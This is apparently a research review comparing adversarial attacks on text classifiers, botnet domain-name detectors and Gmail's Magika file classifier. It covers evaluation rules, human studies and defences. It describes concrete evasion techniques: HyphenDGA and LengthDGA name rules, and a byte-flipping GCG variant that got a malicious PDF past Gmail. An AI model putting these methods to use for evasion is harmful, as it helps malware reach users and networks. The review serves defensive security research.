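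Particle swarm came first under rules that didn't limit how many words an attack could change. A tight limit might well have put beam search first, because it changed fewer words. With embedding neighbours, on Yelp reviews that every search had attacked successfully, particle swarm changed 6.6% of the words on average and beam search changed 3.2%.

This comparison led Drichel and colleagues to include HotFlip among their attacks on domain names. It supports their choice of beam search but doesn't test HotFlip's gradient estimate, because Yoo and colleagues' beam search runs the classifier on every candidate and ranks the candidates by their true scores. Yoo and colleagues did use the gradient to decide which words to change first, with mixed results. On one task with HowNet's replacements, ordering words by gradient size gave a success rate of 68.4% against BERT, compared with 82.6% for a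 random order.

### What human readers make of the results

Rules for preserving meaning are substitutes for human judgement, so several researchers have asked people to judge the altered text. *HotFlip* reports a study of 600 news articles, 150 on each topic, with each article classified by at least three crowd workers. The network had classified all 600 correctly before the attack altered 300 of them, and it then misclassified all 300. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

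A drop of 1.78 points is strong evidence that the edits didn't change the correct label. Readers may still have noticed the edits, since the capital letter in "mooP" is easy to see. Topics are also unusually robust to edits, because a news article mentions its topic in many places, whereas a short review may express its whole opinion in one word.

Xu and colleagues showed crowd workers 50 altered reviews for each of three attacks at two strengths, and asked whether each review was a good paraphrase of the original, how naturally it read and what sentiment it expressed. Workers had to answer at least 80% of the control questions correctly. On short restaurant reviews, only TextFooler produced reasonable paraphrases. HotFlip's texts read almost as naturally as the originals when the attack was weak, and less naturally when it was strong.

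Oddly, TextFooler's texts at the higher attack strength read slightly more naturally than the original reviews. Workers also agreed with the original sentiment more often when the attack was stronger, for both TextFooler and HotFlip. With only 50 texts per condition, these differences could be due to chance.

The study also shows that some automatic checks are unreliable. Word overlap with the original was high for HotFlip texts that workers considered poor paraphrases. A score based on sentence encodings agreed with the workers much better. Xu and colleagues also found that a BERT model trained to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English rated word salad as very acceptable. If a rule relied on such a model, an attacker could try to fool that model as well as the classifier.

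Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants, more than 3,000 texts and nine attacks that change words. Participants recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered and identified 52.38% of the words that the attacks had changed. The 60.3% isn't directly comparable with the accuracy figures from Morris and colleagues, because it leaves out how often people wrongly suspected an unaltered text. Even so, it suggests that a close reader would suspect most of these texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are ineffective where people interact with the system.

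The two kinds of study answer different questions. A spammer who writes "mooP" needs the message to get through and remain readable but doesn't care much whether it looks odd, whereas someone who submits a plagiarised essay needs it to look untouched. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who share an illegal PDF, whose readers know someone altered the file and don't mind as long as the content survives. So a rule against suspicious changes isn't always realistic, even when people read the output.

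### Should the attacker face a limit?

Drichel and colleagues set no limit on how much an attack could change a domain name, because nobody normally reads the lookups and because a detector hardened against small changes may still fail against larger ones.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues demonstrated this danger on text with Charmer, their character attack. They tested two defences that try to recognise misspelled words before a BERT classifier labels a film review. One corrects typos, and the other groups words into clusters and gives the classifier only each word's cluster. Earlier work had tested both defences against attacks that followed five rules. The table shows Charmer's success rate with all five rules, and then with one rule removed at a time.

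| Rule removed | Typo corrector | Word clusters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Leave the first character of a word alone | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Leave the last character of a word alone | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Never change the same word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| Leave words of fewer than four characters alone | 74.6% | 1.0% |

The word clusters appear to withstand almost every attack under all five rules, but they fail on nearly every review when the rule about lowercase letters is dropped. One reason may be that the attacker can then insert spaces, which split a word into pieces that a word-by-word defence doesn't put back together. With all five rules removed, Charmer beat both defences every time.

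The rules were meant to keep every word readable, since people can usually read a word if its first and last letters are intact. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that a review can keep its overall meaning even if one word becomes unreadable, so the rules are stricter than an attacker needs. A defender who relies on such a limit has to be sure that real attackers will respect it.

There is also a good argument for setting some limit, and Drichel and colleagues accept it. An unlimited attack will eventually produce names that really are benign in form, and a detector should let those through.

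A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an operator could generate names with exactly the same distribution as benign ones. A detector that sees only the name would have to treat both groups alike, so

$$\text{false-negative rate} = 1 - \text{false-positive rate}.$$

Any detector, even the best possible one, misses 99% of the operator's names if it wrongly flags 1% of benign names. HotFlip's 96% false-negative rate against the hardened detector therefore doesn't by itself prove that the detector is at fault.

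The argument fits the undefended detector badly, because the attacks exposed real faults in it. HotFlip got 94% of names past the detector with a single character swap, and a randomly generated name with one new character is still almost entirely random. Many of the successful names in the study were also longer than nearly all benign names in the training data.

The argument is more plausible for the hardened detector but still unproven. The successful names resembled benign ones in their lengths and characters, but shuffling the letters of every benign name would preserve both distributions and turn many of the names into gibberish. A better test would be to train a new classifier to separate the successful names from benign ones. If it could do so reliably on names it hadn't seen, the successful names wouldn't be benign in form, and the hardened detector would have missed a difference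 it could have learned.

The botnet operator still succeeds even if the names are perfectly benign in form. Drichel and colleagues conclude that the threat from these attacks is much lower in practice. Their point that attackers rarely have white-box access supports this conclusion, but their point about benign names doesn't. It only shows that better training wouldn't help, so the defender would need evidence other than the name. Film reviews are different because an attacker who turns a negative review into a positive one no longer has a negative review.

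A limit on edits can help diagnose a detector's faults, even when no real attacker would respect the limit. If the detector fails after one swap, it probably has a fault that training could fix, but if it fails only after the attack has rewritten the whole name, the name may really look benign. Reporting the attack's success rate at every number of edits, from one to a complete rewrite, would satisfy both those who want a limit and those who don't.

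### Equal computation on language models

HotFlip's strong results on domain names don't carry over to large language models. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 search methods on four such models, giving each method the same computing budget. HotFlip ranked last, and methods based on continuous relaxation also trailed. HotFlip also usually had the lowest success rate in the earlier tests on BERT. Several differences between the two settings could explain why it did better on domain names.

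One constraint to vary is the size of the alphabet. HotFlip picks the swap with the highest estimated gain, so it tends to pick swaps whose gain it overestimates, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. A 20-character domain name has about 720 possible swaps, since each character can become one of 36 others. A 20-token text has about 610,000 with BERT's vocabulary, and many newer models have larger vocabularies. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest error would be about 3.1 standard deviations among 720 candidates and 4.8 among 610,000. Checking the most promising candidates with forward passes can eliminate most of these mistakes.

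A large vocabulary also makes relaxation harder, because the attacker has to turn each vector or mixture back into one of tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker usually can't choose the length of the string either, and being able to do so accounted for much of the rounding attacks' success on domain names.

The models and goals also differ. The domain-name detector is a small network with two possible outputs, and an attack succeeds once it changes the output, which often takes only one lucky swap. The language models had 8 to 26 billion parameters, and the comparison ranked methods by how far they lowered a loss. Lowering it a lot usually takes many good swaps in a row. The estimate may also be less accurate in a larger and deeper network, although neither study measured this.

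Finally, a large budget favors methods that can make good use of extra computation. In the tests on undefended domain-name detectors, HotFlip made at most five swaps, and two were enough to evade the detectors more than 99% of the time, so a better search had almost no room to improve on it. On a language model, a method that can check its candidates and recover from a bad swap has time to gain an advantage.

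### What a fair comparison has to state

Roth and colleagues divide an attack into its goal, the changes it can make, its search method and its constraints. Yoo and colleagues add the search budget. To test one of these, researchers should keep the others fixed, and where they can't, they should say what differed. For attacks on symbolic inputs, readers need to know:

- Which wrong answers count as a success, and how confident the classifier must be.
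- When the attack stops. TextFooler stops once the label changes, which often leaves the text only just past the boundary. Of the three attacks whose outputs Xu and colleagues tried on BERT, its texts fooled BERT least often.
- How many inputs the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and whether the success rate includes them.
- Which symbols the attacker can use, and whether insertions, deletions and changes of length are possible.
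- The limit on the change and the change the attack actually made, both in the same unit.
- How the attacker turns vectors into strings, including the distance measure and the number of candidates the attacker tries for each input.
- The exact thresholds of any rules for meaning or grammar, and how people judged a sample of the results.
- The number of forward and backward passes, random restarts and sampled strings per input.
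- How the defender trained the classifier, which attacks the training included, and how much the results vary between training runs.

Drichel and colleagues give most of these facts for domain names and have published the code for all their attacks and rounding methods. Other researchers could therefore rerun PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HotFlip with the same edit limit, say two, and the same number of passes through the detector.

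## Tests on real traffic and attacks that need no gradient

An attacker who can't see a detector's gradients may still fool it. Drichel and colleagues tested their detectors of botnet domain names against two simple rule-based attacks and against names that earlier attacks had produced for other detectors. They then ran the detectors on a month of traffic from a company network.

### Hyphens and long names

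The researchers found both rules by comparing the names that had fooled the undefended detector with the training data. The rules exploit the fact that hyphens are rare in the malicious names and very long names are rare in general.

HyphenDGA replaces about half of a name's characters, chosen at random, with hyphens, and keeps the name valid. For example, `kqmvxetb` might become `k-m-x--b`. LengthDGA puts copies of the letter "i" in front of a name until it has 48 characters. Among the successful names, 48 was the most common length after the minimum of seven, and "i" was the most common character after the hyphen. HyphenDGA got 99.9% of names past the undefended detector, and LengthDGA got 96.0%.

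HyphenDGA did as well as the best white-box attacks without using a gradient. Much of the white-box attacks' success on the undefended detector probably came from the same gaps in the training data. LengthDGA's result also strengthens the suspicion that much of the success of Carlini-Wagner with length brute force came from long names.

Using the gradient still had two advantages. The first was that it needed fewer edits. HotFlip got 94.0% of names past the undefended detector with a single swap, while HyphenDGA rewrites half the name. The second was that joint training, on both perturbed vectors and finished names, worked far better against the simple rules than against HotFlip. It lowered the false-negative rate to 40.0% for HyphenDGA and 2.4% for LengthDGA, averaged over all five data splits, although it included neither rule. HotFlip's rate was still 96% on the one split with full results.

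The 2.4% is lower than the undefended detector's miss rate without any attack, which is at least 5.0%. The hardened detector may therefore have learned to treat unusual length as a sign of a malicious name. If so, it could also flag long benign names.

The gradient attacks revealed these two biases, which earlier work had missed. That work had used tools that explain a classifier's decisions and found five other biases in detectors of this kind. Drichel and colleagues searched the successful names for unusually common letter sequences and found no other strong outliers. They repeated the analysis on the hardened detector and found no obvious new patterns.

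### Names made for other detectors

The researchers also tested ready-made names from four earlier attacks, whose designers had used other models and data. DeepDGA and Khaos use generative networks that learn to imitate benign names. Deception imitates benign names with rules that its designers refined against a detector with hand-built features. MaskDGA swaps characters using the gradients of a substitute network. The table shows false-negative rates.

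| Attack | Undefended, average of five splits | Undefended, first split | Jointly trained, first split |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDGA | 34.0% | 25% | 18% |
| Deception | 76.6% | 74% | 74% |
| MaskDGA | 78.0% | 78% | 48% |
| Khaos | 80.4% | 79% | 80% |

An attacker with no access to the detector could therefore get more than three quarters of names past it with three of the four methods. Joint training helped against MaskDGA, which resembles the attacks used in training, but not against Deception or Khaos. This is probably because the training attacks all alter malicious names, while Deception and Khaos build new names that imitate benign ones. Some of these new names may be benign in form.

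The result also depends on the detector's input. An earlier detector, also trained on real failed lookups, caught more than 99% of Deception's names. It probably relied on parts of the full domain name that the newer detector isn't given.

In *The Simpler, the Stealthier* (2026), Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez retested three of these attacks and a fourth, CharBot, which changes two random characters of a benign name. They used a convolutional and a recurrent detector, and for comparison included ordinary botnet names, including Qakbot's, which look random, and Suppobox's, which are made of joined dictionary words.

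| Source of names | Past the convolutional detector | Past the recurrent detector | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qakbot (no attack) | 5.5% | 12.4% | – |
| Suppobox (no attack) | 64.4% | 93.8% | – |
| CharBot | 75.9% | 84.8% | 0.9 seconds |
| Deception | 84.1% | 89.6% | 1.5 seconds |
| MaskDGA | 1.9% | 7.9% | 2.6 hours |
| DeepDGA | 10.2% | 20.9% | 21 hours |

Deception did well again, but MaskDGA did worse than Qakbot's unaltered names. The benign data may explain this, because MaskDGA's original success came partly from underscores in its benign data, and the retest took its benign names from a ranking of popular websites, which probably contained almost no underscores. DeepDGA's names averaged 62 characters and consisted mostly of digits, so its generator may have trained badly. The detectors wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of benign names. At a threshold that flagged fewer of them, every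 attack would get more names through.

Simple rules also suit a botnet better than gradient attacks. Every bot has to produce the same names as the operator, so malware that used a gradient attack would have to carry a neural network or a list of names generated in advance. Defenders who captured one copy of the list could block every name on it. A rule like HyphenDGA needs only a few lines of code and a shared random seed.

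### A month of company traffic

For the test on real traffic, Drichel and colleagues used 373 million failed lookups that they had recorded at Siemens in April 2019 as benign samples. The malicious samples were about 1.2 million names that 46 botnet families generated in the same month. They tested each family separately against all the benign names, then averaged the results over the families and the five detectors. The names came from a different network than the training data and were about 17 months newer.

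| False-positive rate | Malicious names caught, undefended | Malicious names caught, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.5% |

Hardening thus improved detection of ordinary botnet names, although adversarial training often reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Drichel and colleagues suggest that the hardening acted as regularisation, keeping the network from relying too heavily on details of the training data. Detection did not improve for one family, Nymaim2, which was the hardest to detect. The network caught only 10% of its names at a false-positive rate of 0.0037.

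Even a false-positive rate of 0.001 produces about 373,000 false alarms a month on 373 million benign lookups, or about 12,000 a day. Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, in *A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense*, argue that a working detector must stay below this rate because analysts can't keep up with more alarms. Many of the 32 studies they reviewed don't report detection at such low rates.

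The researchers also tested 27 families that appeared after the detectors' training data ended. The average detection rate rose from 75.8% for the undefended detectors to 80.5% for the hardened ones. Just over half of this gain came from one family, enviserv, whose detection rate rose from 33.4% to 99.8%. Without it, the average gain is 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.7.

Hardening improved detection for 21 of the 27 families. It made no difference for one, alien, which both kinds of detector caught every time, and made detection worse for five:

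| Family | Undefended | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| bigviktor | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| qsnatch | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| m0yv | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| chaes | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| necro | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The drops for m0yv, chaes and necro were less than 0.2 percentage points each. Bigviktor and qsnatch each lost about 3.6 points, and the detectors had caught few of their names even before the drop.

### Judging computers by many lookups

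A security system can add up the detector's results over many lookups from each computer, and Drichel and colleagues don't intend the detector to decide from a single name. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, a bot from an average family would trigger about 73 alarms in 100 lookups, while a healthy computer with as many failed lookups would trigger 0.1. Even Nymaim2 would trigger about 10 alarms at its higher threshold, compared with 0.4 for the healthy computer. The researchers conclude that such a system would recognise every family they tested except chaes.

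They also expect it to detect most of the adversarial attacks. This is plausible if the attacker can't test names in advance, because some names would still trigger alarms. But a white-box attacker can run the detector on every name and discard the ones it catches. HotFlip's evasion rate would then rise from 96% to 100% of the names used, and adding up results across lookups wouldn't help.

Combining detectors doesn't solve this problem either. A detector that reads full domain names caught 24.9% of chaes names, so adding one would help against that family. However, when Drichel and colleagues adapted their attacks to a combination of both detectors, they could reliably evade it.

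### Later data and real attackers

The benign recordings date from 2017 and 2019, so they can't show how well the detectors would work today. Drichel and colleagues call their detectors remarkably "time-robust". Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, were much less optimistic about three other neural detectors. They trained each on data from a single year between 2017 and 2025, then tested it on that year and every later one. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of later botnet names. Those trained on 2023 data started well but got much worse within one or two years.

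The two results may be compatible. Most of the 46 families in the Siemens test were probably already in the training data, and 17 months is a short time. In the longer study, the number of families grew from 58 in 2017 to 148 in 2024, with 67 added in the final year. The benign data also changed as popular websites came and went. Retraining helps for a while, but a detector hardened once in 2017 would probably be a poor defence now.

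Real malware also uses hyphens. Lee and colleagues found that their detector missed names such as `osizi-deguq`, mostly from the Gazavat family, because these resemble benign names with a hyphen in the middle. Nothing in the study suggests that Gazavat's operators used gradients or chose hyphens to fool a neural network.

*Gravity Falls* (Wong and Hastings, 2026) followed what was probably a single group of criminals who sent fraudulent text messages from 2022 to 2025. The group's domain names changed from random letters to pairs of dictionary words, then to names that imitated delivery companies and later road-toll agencies. A convolutional detector caught 91.2% of the random names, 4.4% of the word pairs and less than 1% of the later names. The change may have had little to do with detectors, because recipients see the links, and familiar words make them more convincing. The detectors tested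 were older public tools, and one, a recurrent network, caught only 0.2% of the random names.

None of these cases involves PGD, Carlini-Wagner or HotFlip. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) note very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to harm a working system. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods, and HyphenDGA and CharBot show how easy these can be.

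The white-box results on domain names also come from one research group. Among the 32 studies in Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez's review, only this group's study lists HotFlip or Carlini-Wagner among its attacks. The reviewers rate it as one of four highly reproducible studies because its code is public. However, none of the 32 reports the random seeds needed to repeat a training run exactly. The missing seeds matter here because joint training gave very different results on different data splits.

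### Gmail's file classifier

Some real systems expose their gradients. Gmail used a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the weights of the version Gmail was running, so Nasr and colleagues could make a white-box attack on a working system, with Google's permission.

Magika read 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of each file. The attack was a version of GCG, HotFlip's descendant, that changes existing bytes instead of appending new ones. Changing five bytes made Magika misclassify 90% of files when the attack could change any byte. On seven common file types, 13 bytes were enough to reach 90% when the attack could change only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments.

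Fooling Magika is only one step towards getting malware through Gmail. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack with one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus scanners missed it. They also had to remove its ".pdf" extension, because Gmail also uses extensions to choose a scanner. The altered file reached their second account and still opened normally on a Linux computer.

Keeping Magika's weights secret would help, but not much. Nasr and colleagues trained another copy with a different random seed and attacked it. With ten bytes changed, 35% of the files also fooled the original. Attacking many copies at once brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack.

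Adversarial training worked poorly here, unlike on domain names. Training against 10-byte changes reduced accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training allowed for still succeeded almost every time. One reason for the difference may be that Magika has to distinguish 113 file types, while the domain-name detector has only two classes.

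The researchers instead scrambled the bytes with a secret key before the network read them, using one round of AES encryption. An attacker who trained 512 copies of the network with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Gmail adopted this defence. It protects against attacks built on copies, but an attacker could still succeed with the key and the weights, or by testing enough files on the real system.

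*PhishLang* (2024) reports better results from adversarial training for a classifier that detects fraudulent websites. The researchers retrained the classifier on adversarial examples, then tested it on new sites reported in July 2024. Detection rose by 8.5% for sites that manipulate the structure of the page and by 8.3% for sites that disguise their text with unusual encodings. Real attackers already used these tricks, so the test measures a practical benefit, but it doesn't show how the classifier would withstand a gradient attack.
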